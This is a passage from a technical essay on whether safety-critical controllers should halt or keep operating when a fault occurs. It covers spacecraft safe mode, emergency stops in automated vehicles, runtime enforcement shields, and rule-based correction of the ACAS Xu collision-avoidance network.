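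### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft moving at many kilometres per second can halt most of its activity. In safe mode it stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps an antenna available for commands, and waits for engineers on the ground. Part of its controller keeps running to point the panels. Between planets there is usually nothing to hit, and the spacecraft follows the same path whether or not its instruments are working. Premise 1 is therefore true, because the spacecraft keeps moving, but premise 2 is false, because the motion is harmless.

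NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Engineers restored normal operation within about three days, and the flyby went ahead. Stopping during the flyby would have meant losing observations that the probe could never repeat, so the team had set it to recover from faults by itself and continue its programme in the days around the flyby.

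Stopping can mean losing the entire mission when a spacecraft is entering orbit or landing. A probe usually arrives at a planet too fast for gravity to capture it, so it has to fire its engine against its motion near its closest approach. If the computer stops the engine and waits for instructions, the probe may fly past the planet and into an orbit around the Sun. A Mars lander takes about seven minutes from entering the atmosphere to touching down. A radio signal from Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so the landing may be over before anyone on Earth knows it has begun.

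Mission designers therefore restrict or disable safe mode during these phases. Depending on the spacecraft, a fault may instead trigger a switch to a second computer or a restart that resumes the sequence where it left off. The software and computers may be the same as in cruise, but the spacecraft no longer has a state in which it can wait.

### Road vehicles lie between

A car can stop almost anywhere, but not every stopping place is safe to stay in. The standard vocabulary for automated driving reflects this in the term "minimal risk condition", which means a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or the automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The term is weaker than "safe state" because it covers a car parked on the hard shoulder but can also cover one stopped in its own lane, if the system could not reach a safer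 place.

Choosing where and how to stop requires computing, so the hardest case is a car that has lost all its computers. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, built a prototype for a complete electrical and electronic failure, such as one caused by a lightning strike or an electromagnetic attack. They consider full braking typically the safest choice in slow city traffic on a dry road. But on a motorway it could cause a rear-end collision, on a wet road the tyres could lose their grip, and on a level crossing the car could stop on the rails.

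The solution is to plan the stop before the failure. While the electronics still work, a planning unit repeatedly calculates how hard the car should brake if everything failed within the next quarter of a second or so. It stores the result mechanically, as the position of a hydraulic valve. A watchdog signal holds a second valve shut. When the electronics fail, the signal stops and the second valve opens, letting stored pressure reach the brakes through the first valve, which stays in position. The car then brakes at constant pressure, without electricity, until it stops.

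Because the exact moment of failure is unknown, the planner treats every moment in the coming interval as equally likely and chooses the valve position with the lowest expected risk. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move, and a failure during that time can be dangerous. For example, as the car approaches a level crossing, the planner must at some point switch from stopping before the rails to stopping beyond them. If the failure comes while the valve is moving between those two settings, the car could stop on the rails. Another valve therefore selects a fixed default, such as full braking, until the movement is complete.

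Beyerer and colleagues tested the parts separately. They installed the brake hardware in a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 stops on a closed site from about 30, 50 and 70 kilometres an hour. For each combination of speed and valve setting, the car's path along the road was repeatable to within six metres. In 36 other drives, without the prototype, the sideways deviation after 90 metres of braking had a standard deviation of just under one metre. The planner ran only in simulated traffic, and the device that would hold the steering wheel in place did not yet exist. The results support the idea that such a stop is predictable enough to plan. They do not show how many accidents it would prevent, because that depends on how other drivers react, which the simulations did not model realistically.

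The prototype also shows that a system can satisfy premise 4, that it can find a better output in time, by finishing the computation before the fault occurs. The result looks like a plain halt from outside, but the system chose the braking force for that stretch of road while it was still working correctly.

Moving again after a stop can also be a mistake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise stated in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying put. Cruise changed the software that controls the car's response after a collision.

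Pulling over is normally the better way to reach a minimal risk condition, since a car at the kerb endangers fewer people than one in a lane. In this crash, the decision to pull over relied on an incorrect estimate of the pedestrian's location. Staying still would have prevented her second injury, though not the first impact. The crash therefore supports halting, at least when a vehicle has just hit something and its control system has not identified what is underneath it.

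Driverless taxis have also drawn the opposite complaint, that they stop too readily. San Francisco's fire department reported that they had obstructed its crews dozens of times in 2023. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo taxis stood still at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

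Each of those cars, taken alone, was behaving cautiously. When one car stops for confirmation on an ordinary day, the short wait does little harm, and premise 3 is false because a person can help. In the power cut, the whole fleet needed the same remote staff at once, so the event that made the cars need this backup also overloaded it. Ariane's second navigation unit had a similar weakness, although the consequences in San Francisco were far milder.

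### What separates good stops from bad ones

The cases differ most in what happens after the stop and in who can take over. The table shows where each of the four premises is true. Halting is the wrong response where all four are true.

| What halts | 1. Does the system keep moving? | 2. Is it unsafe without the output? | 3. Is nobody able to take over? | 4. Is a better output available in time? |
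|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501: both navigation units | Yes | Yes | Yes, both units had the same error | Yes, a best estimate |
| Air France 447: the autopilot | Yes | Yes, unless someone flies | Two pilots, who lost control | Perhaps, by holding pitch and thrust |
| Factory robot: the arm | For a moment | Rarely | Staff can attend to it | Not needed |
| Taxiing aircraft: its movement | Until the brakes stop it | Only if it blocks other aircraft | Other monitors and the brakes still work | Often, after slowing down |
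| Spacecraft between planets: its normal work | Yes, harmlessly | No | Engineers have days | Not needed |
| Spacecraft during landing: the landing sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a restart or second computer is fast enough |
| Driverless taxi: its movement | Until it stops | Depends on the place | Remote staff, unless overloaded | Often, but not after every collision |

A good stop ends in a condition that is acceptable for as long as it will last, and for everyone nearby. A taxi stopped at a dark junction may be safe for its passenger for an hour, but a fire engine behind it cannot wait that long. The system must also be able to reach that condition with the parts that still work. The robot's brakes and the prototype's hydraulics meet this requirement because they need no electricity when they have to act.

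If a system stops and hands control to a backup, the backup must not share the original fault and must be ready to take over. A backup running identical software shares the fault, and a crew that first learns of trouble when the autopilot disconnects may not be ready. Duplicating the equipment or adding a person is not enough by itself, and a designer has to ask which single event could disable both the main system and its backup.

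A halt should also stop only as much as the fault requires. The Ariane rocket was lost because the whole unit shut down, when stopping only the alignment function would have been harmless. Any system or person relying on an output also has to be able to tell when it has stopped. Ariane's main computer processed a failure report as flight data, and the A330's pilots heard the stall warning end while the aircraft was still stalled. TCAS II avoids this confusion by using a separate failure message.

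Some of these conditions change during a single journey. A spacecraft's designers know months ahead when it will land, so they can plan a different rule for each dangerous phase. But a car may pass from an empty street to a level crossing within seconds, so a fixed instruction to stop, or never to stop, will be wrong for part of the trip.

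## What can a monitor enforce if it is not allowed to stop the system?

A monitor that is not allowed to stop the controller has to find a permitted output at every control step, but some rules do not always leave one. Runtime enforcement is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a monitor can impose on a running program. It began in computer security, where stopping a program usually does little harm, and only later turned to systems that have to keep running.

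### Halting before a violation

The theory began in 2000 with *Enforceable Security Policies*, in which Schneider examined what a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it just before a violation. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

Schneider's monitor runs a security automaton alongside the program. The automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labeled with the program steps it allows. Suppose a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and reading a file moves it from the first to the second. The second state has no arrow for sending, so if the program tries to send a message after reading a file, the monitor terminates the program before the message leaves.

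Since the monitor knows only the past and the step about to happen, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, if an execution σ breaks a safety property *P*, it has a finite beginning σ′ that no continuation can rescue:

if σ is not in *P*, then some finite beginning σ′ of σ exists such that σ′τ is not in *P* for any continuation τ

The rule about messages is a safety property. "Every user eventually gets the printer" is not, because after any finite wait the user may still get it. "Every user gets the printer within ten seconds" is a safety property, but halting cannot enforce it, because the ten seconds still run out while the program is stopped and the user is waiting. If the limit is ten program steps instead, halting can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

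Schneider makes this point about access to computer resources, but it applies equally to an aircraft, whose position changes whether or not its program is running. Basin (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passing of time and the motion of the plant are both in the second group. Schneider nevertheless saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, because most requirements for such systems are safety properties. They are, but many also involve time, which a monitor can only observe.

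### Editing actions or holding them back

A monitor can also intervene without ending the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed edit automata, which can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one that it did not. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that an execution which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

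Edit automata can enforce every safety property that halting can, and some other rules. In one example, a user may request credentials any number of times and must then log in, but never as the administrator. A series of requests breaks this rule until a permitted login follows it. The edit automaton therefore withholds the requests from the rest of the system, while the program continues as if they had gone through. Once a permitted login arrives, the automaton releases the whole series. Databases handle transactions similarly. The enforcers of Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier also delay actions, keeping them in a buffer until the execution has proved safe.

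Holding an action back works only if the action has the same effect later. Ligatti and colleagues mention two cases where this fails. A monitor cannot withhold an email while the program waits for the reply, and it cannot withhold an action whose effect depends on when it happens. The effect of an aileron command depends on timing, because a command that would level an aircraft's wings now may be wrong three seconds later, when the bank angle has changed.

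### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues reject halting, inserting or suppressing actions, and buffering for reactive systems, which receive an input and must produce an output at every step. They propose a shield, a component between the controller and the plant that "cannot insert or delete time steps, and cannot halt". If it inserted an extra action, the plant would receive two outputs in one step, and if it suppressed one, the plant would receive none. Buffering would leave the plant without an output until the controller's later behaviour was known. The shield can therefore intervene only by replacing the current output with another, immediately and without knowing future inputs.

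A shield *S* reads both the input and the output of the controller *D*. It has to meet two requirements:

- Correctness: the controller and the shield together obey the rules φ, even if the controller alone does not. In symbols, *D* ∘ *S* ⊨ φ.
- Minimum interference: the shield changes an output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

The first requirement alone would allow a shield that ignored the controller and always gave the same safe output. The second preserves the controller's good behavior that the rules do not describe. An engineer can build a shield from the rules without seeing the controller's code, so the same shield works with any controller that has the same inputs and outputs. This is useful when the controller comes from another company or is too complex to verify.

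### A traffic light with three rules

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the method with the crossing of a highway and a farm road. At each step the controller receives a signal *p*, which is 1 if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and sets each road's light to red or green. A real controller might also take account of car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather. The shield enforces only three rules:

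1. The two lights are never green at the same time.
2. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights are red.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other. Both lights must be red in between.

The first two rules concern a single step, so a truth table is enough to enforce them.

| Emergency vehicle (*p*) | Controller: highway, farm road | Shield: highway, farm road |
|---|---|---|
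| 0 | red, red | red, red |
| 0 | red, green | red, green |
| 0 | green, red | green, red |
| 0 | green, green | **green, red** |
| 1 | red, red | red, red |
| 1 | red, green | **red, red** |
| 1 | green, red | **red, red** |
| 1 | green, green | **red, red** |

The shield changes only the outputs in bold. In the fourth row it could equally have chosen green for the farm road, or red for both. If *h* and *f* stand for the two lights, with 1 for green, the table reduces to two formulas:

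*h*′ = ¬*p* ∧ *h*

*f*′ = ¬*p* ∧ ¬*h* ∧ *f*

The finished circuit has three logic gates and no memory.

The third rule depends on the previous step, so the shield needs an automaton. It has three permitted states: H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red). From H or F, the lights can stay as they are or change to B. From B, they can change to any of the three states, unless an emergency vehicle is coming, in which case both lights have to be red.

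Suppose the automaton is in F and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep the farm road green or make both lights red. It also needs a state from which to check the controller's next output, but nobody knows which of the two permitted outputs the controller should have given. The construction therefore keeps both F and B as possible states, and counts the next output as a new error only if it is wrong from both. Bloem and colleagues call this principle "innocent until proved guilty". Without it, one mistake could lead the shield to reject later outputs that were reasonable.

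The shield was tested on a traffic light controller with two planted bugs. Under rare conditions, the first bug turned the highway light green immediately after the farm road's green. The shield made both lights red for one step, and in the next step the controller's green for the highway was legal. If the shield had kept the farm road green instead, it would have had to change the next output too. The second bug left the farm road light green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned it red in the same step.

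The first correction also shows how much safety depends on a rule's wording. Rule 3 requires at least one step with both lights red but doesn't specify how long a step lasts. If a step lasts half a second, a car may still be in the crossing when the other road gets its green light, even though the shield has followed every rule.

### Finding the last moment for a correction

A monitor that waits for a violation may act too late. Bloem and colleagues show this with an automaton that has two safe states and an unsafe one. The system stays in the first safe state as long as its output equals its input, and otherwise moves to the second. There, the next input alone determines whether the system becomes unsafe. Their monitor, called a shield, can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to intervene in the first state, before any rule has been broken.

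To find these moments in advance, the shield's designers treat enforcement as a safety game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an input, the system responds with an output, and the two choices determine the next state. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever inputs the environment picks.

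An algorithm can calculate the winning region by elimination. It starts with all the safe states and removes each one where some environment input makes every possible output lead out of the remaining set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the small example, the algorithm removes the second state in the first round because a bad input there leads to the unsafe state whatever the output. It keeps the first state because the system can always respond with a matching output.

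For a system with finitely many states and worst-case inputs, the winning region corresponds to the safe set defined earlier. A shield therefore intervenes only when the controller's output would take the system out of that region.

The traffic light example explains the method clearly, but it is an easy case. All three permitted states are in the winning region, since the shield can always turn both lights red. An aircraft in a close encounter has no output that is always safe, because whether left, right or straight ahead is safe depends on where the intruder is.

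### Limiting the length of a correction

A correction may have to last more than one step, because the controller's next outputs may not fit the state in which the shield left the system. Bloem and colleagues limit its length with *k*-stabilisation. Once a violation has become unavoidable for some future input, the shield may deviate from the controller's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the current one.

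A counter tracks the recovery. It is zero in normal operation, jumps to *k* when the controller makes an error, and then counts down. If a second error occurs while the counter is above one, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces every rule but no longer tries to keep its changes small. Unlike a fail-safe system in the usual sense, it keeps supplying outputs. A shield with *k* = 1 changes only the faulty output and can never enter this mode. The synthesis tool tries *k* = 1 first and raises *k* by one each time no shield exists for the current value.

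This design assumes that errors are rare. A controller with a persistent fault would soon force a shield with a higher *k* into fail-safe mode, where the system would still follow the rules but might lose much of the performance the controller was meant to provide.

For some rules no finite *k* is enough. For example, a rule may require a controller to choose one of two routes at the start and keep to it. If the controller's first output is invalid, the shield has to pick a route. If the shield picks the left one and the controller then outputs the right one at every step, the shield can enforce the rule only by overruling the controller forever, so a single mistake leads the shield to effectively replace the controller.

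Pandya and Wakankar (2020) compare several later definitions in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*. An unconditional limit of *k* steps on deviation is often impossible, because a controller that errs for more than *k* steps in a row may need correcting at every step. One variant of the *k*-stabilising shield may therefore deviate for as long as the errors continue, but must stop within *k* steps after they end. A burst-error shield has no fixed limit and makes the smallest possible change at each step. Their own *e,d*-shield makes at most *d* changes over any stretch with at most *e* errors.

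### How long it takes to build a shield

All this calculation takes place before the system runs. During operation, the shield is a small circuit that only looks up the right response. For the three traffic rules, Bloem and colleagues' tool produced a shield with *k* = 1 in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 41 gates and 5 latches, which are one-bit memory cells.

Their second test case was an arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared data connection. One of its rules forbids a new transfer until a locked burst of four has finished. The shield for this rule had 77 gates and 4 latches. The researchers introduced a counting error that made the arbiter start the next burst too early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter received no signal that the burst had been blocked, so it waited out a burst that had never begun. The two agreed again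 only after that burst would have ended. The repair kept to the rule but lost one burst. That loss is harmless on a chip but would matter more if the controller were tracking an aircraft's position.

The calculation grew quickly as the arbiter's set of rules got larger. The table compares Bloem and colleagues' times with those of Pandya and Wakankar's newer tool.

| Arbiter rules enforced | States in the rules | Outputs | Bloem and colleagues | Pandya and Wakankar |
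|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 s (*k* = 1) | 0.002 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 s (*k* = 2) | 0.2 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 65 s (*k* = 2) | 0.25 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 242 s (*k* = 2) | 0.017 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | over an hour | 1.27 s |

The first and last rows have the same number of states, but the last has more than twice as many outputs, and the time rose from a tenth of a second to more than an hour. The newer tool is far faster, but the times are not directly comparable because it ran on different hardware and built burst-error shields, which do not have to stay within a limit *k*.

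Bloem and colleagues also tried ten common patterns of rules, and the results varied widely. For "*p* must happen within 256 steps", the tool took 33 seconds and produced 134 gates. For a more complicated pattern with a limit of only 16 steps, it took 377 seconds and produced 13,140 gates. They do not expect this growth to matter in practice, because the critical rules of a system are usually few and simple. That may be right for a chip, but enforcing even a short rule such as "stay 500 feet from the intruder" requires a model of how two aircraft move, which has far more than 18 states.

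### The price of never stopping

Unlike repair, halting is always available. A halting monitor only has to check that the steps so far have obeyed the rules. A shield needs a permitted output for every input in every reachable state, and that output must leave the shield able to respond to the next input.

A pump that drains a tank makes the difference clear. At each step, the controller learns whether the water level is high and switches the pump on or off. Two rules apply:

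- If the level is high, the pump must be on.
- After a step in which it was on, the pump must rest for one step.

If the level is high for two steps in a row, the pump has to be on in the first step. In the second, leaving it on breaks the resting rule and turning it off breaks the level rule. No earlier correction would have helped, because the first step allowed no choice. The starting state is therefore outside the winning region, and no shield can enforce both rules.

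A security automaton enforces both rules. It permits the first "on" and terminates the controller before the controller can give a second command. Stopping after one command breaks neither rule, because the rules apply only to steps in which the controller gives a command.

Halting the controller stops new commands, but the tank keeps filling. In a plain control loop, the hold circuit also repeats the last command, so the pump keeps running without the rest it needs. If the engineer rewrites the rules to cover what the pump does in every control period, with or without a new command, halting can no longer enforce them. Halting's extra enforcement power comes from assuming that the process ends when the commands do, which is reasonable for a program that reads files but not for a pump or an aircraft.

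Schneider had already noted that a monitor required to continue the execution could enforce fewer rules than one that ends it, and that this requirement would bring "no apparent gain". That seems right for ordinary programs, but a machine in motion gains continued control, including the ability to meet deadlines. If a controller must send a signal within 256 steps, a shield can send it on the last permitted step, whereas a halted controller will miss the deadline in real time.

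When no shield exists, the synthesis tool reports this before the system goes into service, and the designer has to change the rules. The designer could let the pump run without a rest while the level is high, and accept some wear. That requires deciding which harm is worse, which no algorithm can do from the rules alone.

A designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields for programs that learn by trial and error and so sometimes try dangerous actions. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the program chooses it, while a pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the options beforehand. Where chance plays a part and no action is certain to be safe, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. Some shields do the calculation between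 decisions because the full table would be too large to compute in advance. One such method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the survey recommends it only where the program can safely wait for the answer. An aircraft could use it only with a plan for late answers.

### Enforcement between the ticks of the clock

The methods so far assume a finite number of states, but distance and speed vary continuously. Könighofer and colleagues note that, for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, finding the least restrictive enforcer is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Practical methods, including most filters for continuous commands, therefore use simplified models or set stricter limits than safety requires.

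*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules with a hybrid automaton. Each state of the automaton is a mode of operation, such as "cruise" or "decelerate", with equations for how distance and speed change and limits within which the mode is allowed. At each clock tick, the enforcer can pass on, suppress or delay the controller's command. It can also insert a command between ticks if the continuous motion is about to cross a limit. When the enforcer suppresses a command, the previous one stays in force, so there is no gap.

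The framework has its own version of the price of never stopping. A rule is enforceable only if every permitted state offers an action that leads to another permitted state. "Do not hit the car in front" fails this test on its own, because a car can be one metre away and closing fast. The designer has to add limits on speed at each distance, and Sarwar and colleagues derive them from a formula:

*V*<sub>safe</sub> = √(*V*<sub>f</sub>² + 2*K*(*d* − *S*<sub>d</sub>))

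*V*<sub>f</sub> is the speed of the front car, *K* is the strongest braking, *d* is the distance between the cars, and *S*<sub>d</sub> is the minimum distance. The formula is conservative because it leaves out the distance the front car travels while the other car brakes.

They tested the enforcer on a faulty adaptive cruise control, which is supposed to keep a car at least 10 metres behind the one in front. The car starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and the car in front drives at a constant 13.9. The controller sends one event per second and accelerates too much, so that without the enforcer the distance falls below 10 metres within 15 seconds. The enforcer intervened four times:

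- It delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the distance had grown to 100 metres.
- At 5.22 seconds, when the distance fell below 100 metres again, it inserted a command to hold the speed.
- At 9 seconds it suppressed another acceleration.
- At 10.67 seconds, with 70 metres left, it inserted a command to slow down.

After 15 seconds the cars were still almost 56 metres apart. The second and fourth interventions happened between ticks, when an ordinary shield could not have acted.

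The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, against a control period of one second. For a real-time system the longest response matters more than the average, and Sarwar and colleagues do not give it for this run. The enforcer also intervened early. At 70 metres, their own formula with braking of 6 metres per second squared allows a speed of about 30 metres per second, and the car was travelling at 19. The automaton's thresholds presumably have to suit faster cars too, but here they led the enforcer to overrule commands that were not yet dangerous. It interfered as little as the automaton allowed, but still more than the 10-metre rule required.

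The study covers one simulated sequence of 16 events, with exact measurements. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and tests on real hardware to future work. The car in front also drives at a constant speed, which is perhaps the most important simplification, since a driver needs a safe distance mainly in case that car brakes.

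## How can a neural network's collision avoidance advice be corrected in flight?

A shield for collision avoidance would need a model of how two aircraft move. Two methods for ACAS Xu do not need one, because they correct the network's advice for a single moment without predicting how the aircraft will move. The self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues rearranges the network's five scores so that they satisfy a set of written rules. A Safety Net returns the network's answer except in states where engineers already know it is wrong. In those states, it returns a stored answer from the original advisory table.

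### Rules about the order of the scores

Leino and colleagues write each rule as a safe-ordering constraint, a pair ⟨*P*, *Q*⟩. The precondition *P* describes the inputs to which the rule applies. The postcondition *Q* states which scores must be higher than which others. A network *f* obeys the rule at an input *x* if

*P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*))

that is, if either the rule does not apply or the scores are in a permitted order. *P* can be any test that a program can carry out on the inputs. *Q* may contain only comparisons between two scores, with "and" or "or" between them.

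Let *y*<sub>0</sub> be the score for "clear of conflict" and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>4</sub> the scores for the four turns, with the highest score marking the best advisory. The head-on rule then has the postcondition

*y*<sub>0</sub> < *y*<sub>1</sub> or *y*<sub>0</sub> < *y*<sub>2</sub> or *y*<sub>0</sub> < *y*<sub>3</sub> or *y*<sub>0</sub> < *y*<sub>4</sub>

so at least one turn must outrank "clear of conflict". Nine of the ten rules in the *Reluplex* paper have this form. The tenth sets a fixed limit for the "clear of conflict" score, and Leino and colleagues leave it out because they consider the exact scores less meaningful than their order.

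### How the layer rearranges the scores

The layer runs after the network and receives both the input and the five scores. It works in six steps:

1. It checks the scores against the rules. If they obey every rule, it passes them on unchanged.
2. Otherwise it collects the postconditions of all rules that apply to this input and rewrites them as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that must all hold, and satisfying any one alternative is enough.
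3. It moves to the front of the list the alternatives that allow the network's first choice to stay first.
4. It takes the first alternative that does not contradict itself. To test this, it builds a graph with one node per advisory and an arrow from the higher to the lower advisory in each comparison. If the arrows form a loop, an advisory would have to outrank itself, so the layer rejects that alternative.
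5. It puts the five advisories in an order that follows the arrows, keeping the network's first choice in first place if the arrows permit it.
6. It sorts the network's scores from highest to lowest and gives the highest to the first advisory in the new order, the next highest to the second, and so on.

Leino and colleagues give an example using the rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Suppose the network's scores in that situation are [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. The first score, for "clear of conflict", is the lowest, so the network breaks the rule.

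The rule has four alternatives, one for each turn that "clear of conflict" could outrank. Putting it above weak left would move weak left out of first place, so that alternative goes last on the list. The other three are equally good by this test, and the example assumes that the layer picks "clear of conflict above weak right". The graph then has one arrow and no loop. One permitted order is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left, and the layer assigns the sorted scores 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 in that order.

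| Advisory | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The corrected output is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500], and weak left is still the best advisory. The layer only rearranges the existing scores, but here it moves three of the five. With the alternative "clear of conflict above strong left", it could have made a smaller correction by swapping only the two lowest scores, giving [140, 900, 300, 100, 500]. Both outputs satisfy the rule, and the method does not guarantee that the layer will choose the smaller change.

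### What the layer guarantees

Leino and colleagues prove three properties of the layer. The first is safety, meaning that if some order of the scores obeys all the rules that apply, the layer's output obeys them too. This holds for every possible input, including untested ones.

When the rules contradict each other, the layer abstains by returning a special symbol in place of its scores. The second property, also established by the proof, is that the layer abstains only in this case. Without this condition, a layer that always abstained would count as safe.

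The third property, transparency, protects the network's first choice. If *F*(*x*) is the network's first choice at *x* and *F*<sup>Φ</sup>(*x*) is the first choice after correction under the rules Φ, then

if some permitted order puts *F*(*x*) first, *F*<sup>Φ</sup>(*x*) = *F*(*x*)

The layer therefore never turns a correct first choice into a wrong one, as long as the rules never forbid the correct advisory. The rule about slow intruders can't forbid it, because that rule only keeps "clear of conflict" out of last place. But the head-on rule could, if "clear of conflict" were the best advice in some state it covers. The layer would still overrule that advice, because Leino and colleagues give the rules priority over accuracy.

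Transparency does not help when the layer has to replace the network's first choice, as it does whenever the network breaks the head-on rule. The layer then uses a heuristic that aims to keep as much of the network's original ranking as possible.

The nine ACAS Xu rules do not contradict each other at any input, so a layer that enforces only these rules never abstains. A designer who adds a rule has to check again for contradictions. If the rules still contradict each other at some input, the aircraft gets no scores for that input and depends on whatever fallback the designer chose in advance.

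### One state at a time

ACAS Xu combines the scores of several states the aircraft might be in, so a rule can hold for each state's scores and still fail for the combined scores.

Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and, based on the sensor readings, is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the nose. The head-on rule covers both positions. If the intruder is on the left, the network scores weak right at 600, "clear of conflict" at 500, weak left at 100 and the strong turns at zero. If it is on the right, the scores for the two weak turns are swapped. A turn scores highest in both positions, so the network's output already satisfies the rule and the layer changes nothing. But when the scores are averaged over the two positions, "clear of conflict" gets 500 and each weak turn gets 350, so the system would advise "clear of conflict", which violates the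 rule in both positions.

The designer could apply the rules to the total instead, but would then have to decide whether a rule applies when only some of the possible states meet its precondition. If the layer abstains for one of the possible states, the designer also has to decide whether to leave that state out of the sum or treat the whole advisory as missing.

### Results on 45 networks

Leino and colleagues tested the layer on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which broke at least one rule that applied to them. They compared the layer with ART, a method that retrains a network to obey the rules. ART adds a correctness loss, which measures how badly the network breaks the rules, to the quantity that training minimises. If the correctness loss reaches zero, the network provably obeys the rules, but training does not always reduce it to zero.

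| Networks | Method | Networks that obey the rules | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | None | 0 | 100% |
| 36 unsafe | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 unsafe | Self-correcting layer | 36 | 100% |
| 9 safe | None | 9 | 100% |
| 9 safe | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| 9 safe | Self-correcting layer | 9 | 100% |

The layer made predictions up to eight times slower, but this amounted to only about 0.26 milliseconds each.

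The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original networks. The data that Julian and colleagues used to train those networks are not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network and treated the original network's answers as correct. The original networks therefore score 100 per cent by definition, even where they are wrong. If the layer had replaced a dangerous advisory with the right one, the test would have counted that as an error. Some of the changes that lowered ART's accuracy could likewise be improvements. Agreement with the original networks is also a weak standard because Boniol and colleagues found that they often chose a different advisory from the table in states that called for a turn.

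None of the test inputs led to a violation that would have forced the layer to replace the network's first choice. *Reluplex* showed that such violations exist, but they are rare enough for random sampling to miss. The 100 per cent result therefore shows only that the layer leaves ordinary advice unchanged. It doesn't measure the quality of the advice when the layer has to overrule the network, which is when the choice matters most.

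In a second test, the network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of 500 rules requires the same answer throughout a small region around one example. The original network provably obeyed 328 rules. ART raised this to 481 but lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 96.8 per cent, whereas the layer enforced all 500 without lowering accuracy. However, each rule's required answer is the one the original network gives at the centre of the region, so if that answer is wrong, the layer makes the network wrong throughout the region.

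The layer's running time hardly depends on the size of the network. It added 0.77 milliseconds to an image classifier with about a million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with about 24 million. In the worst case, the layer must try every combination of the rules' alternatives, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules. Three rules with four alternatives each give 64 combinations. The layer usually finds a workable one early, and in experiments with random rules, only the number of possible outputs noticeably affected the running time. The measured times are averages, and a certified aircraft system would also need a limit on the slowest case.

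### Why obeying every rule may not prevent a collision

The layer has no model of how the aircraft move, so it is easy to add to any network but cannot account for where the aircraft will be a second later.

During a head-on encounter, a network could advise weak left and weak right in alternate seconds and still obey the head-on rule every time, because a turn always outranks "clear of conflict". The turns would cancel out, and the aircraft would stay close to its original course and might collide with the other aircraft. The near mid-air collisions that Bak and Tran found with the original networks also came from sequences of advisories. To establish that corrected networks avoid them, researchers would have to simulate or analyse whole encounters with the layer in place, which Leino and colleagues did not do in their experiments.

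The rules also have abrupt cutoffs. The head-on rule covers intruders up to 1,800 feet away, so at 1,801 feet the layer allows "clear of conflict." As shown earlier, by the time the rule applies at those speeds, no turn can prevent a near mid-air collision. A designer could write a more useful rule in the same form that applies from much further out. But the layer can only correct advice that breaks one of its rules, and nine rules cover a small part of what a collision avoidance system has to get right.

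### Safety Nets over boxes of inputs

The original advisory table contains an advisory for every state on its grid, so engineers can use it as a far more complete specification than any list of rules. Damour and colleagues used it this way in 2021 in the first Safety Net for ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, the design divides the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. For each box, a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. If the tool can't confirm this, the safety net stores the table entries for that box.

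In flight, a check module first tests whether the current state lies in a box stored in the safety net. If it does, the aircraft gets the table's advice. Otherwise, it gets the network's.

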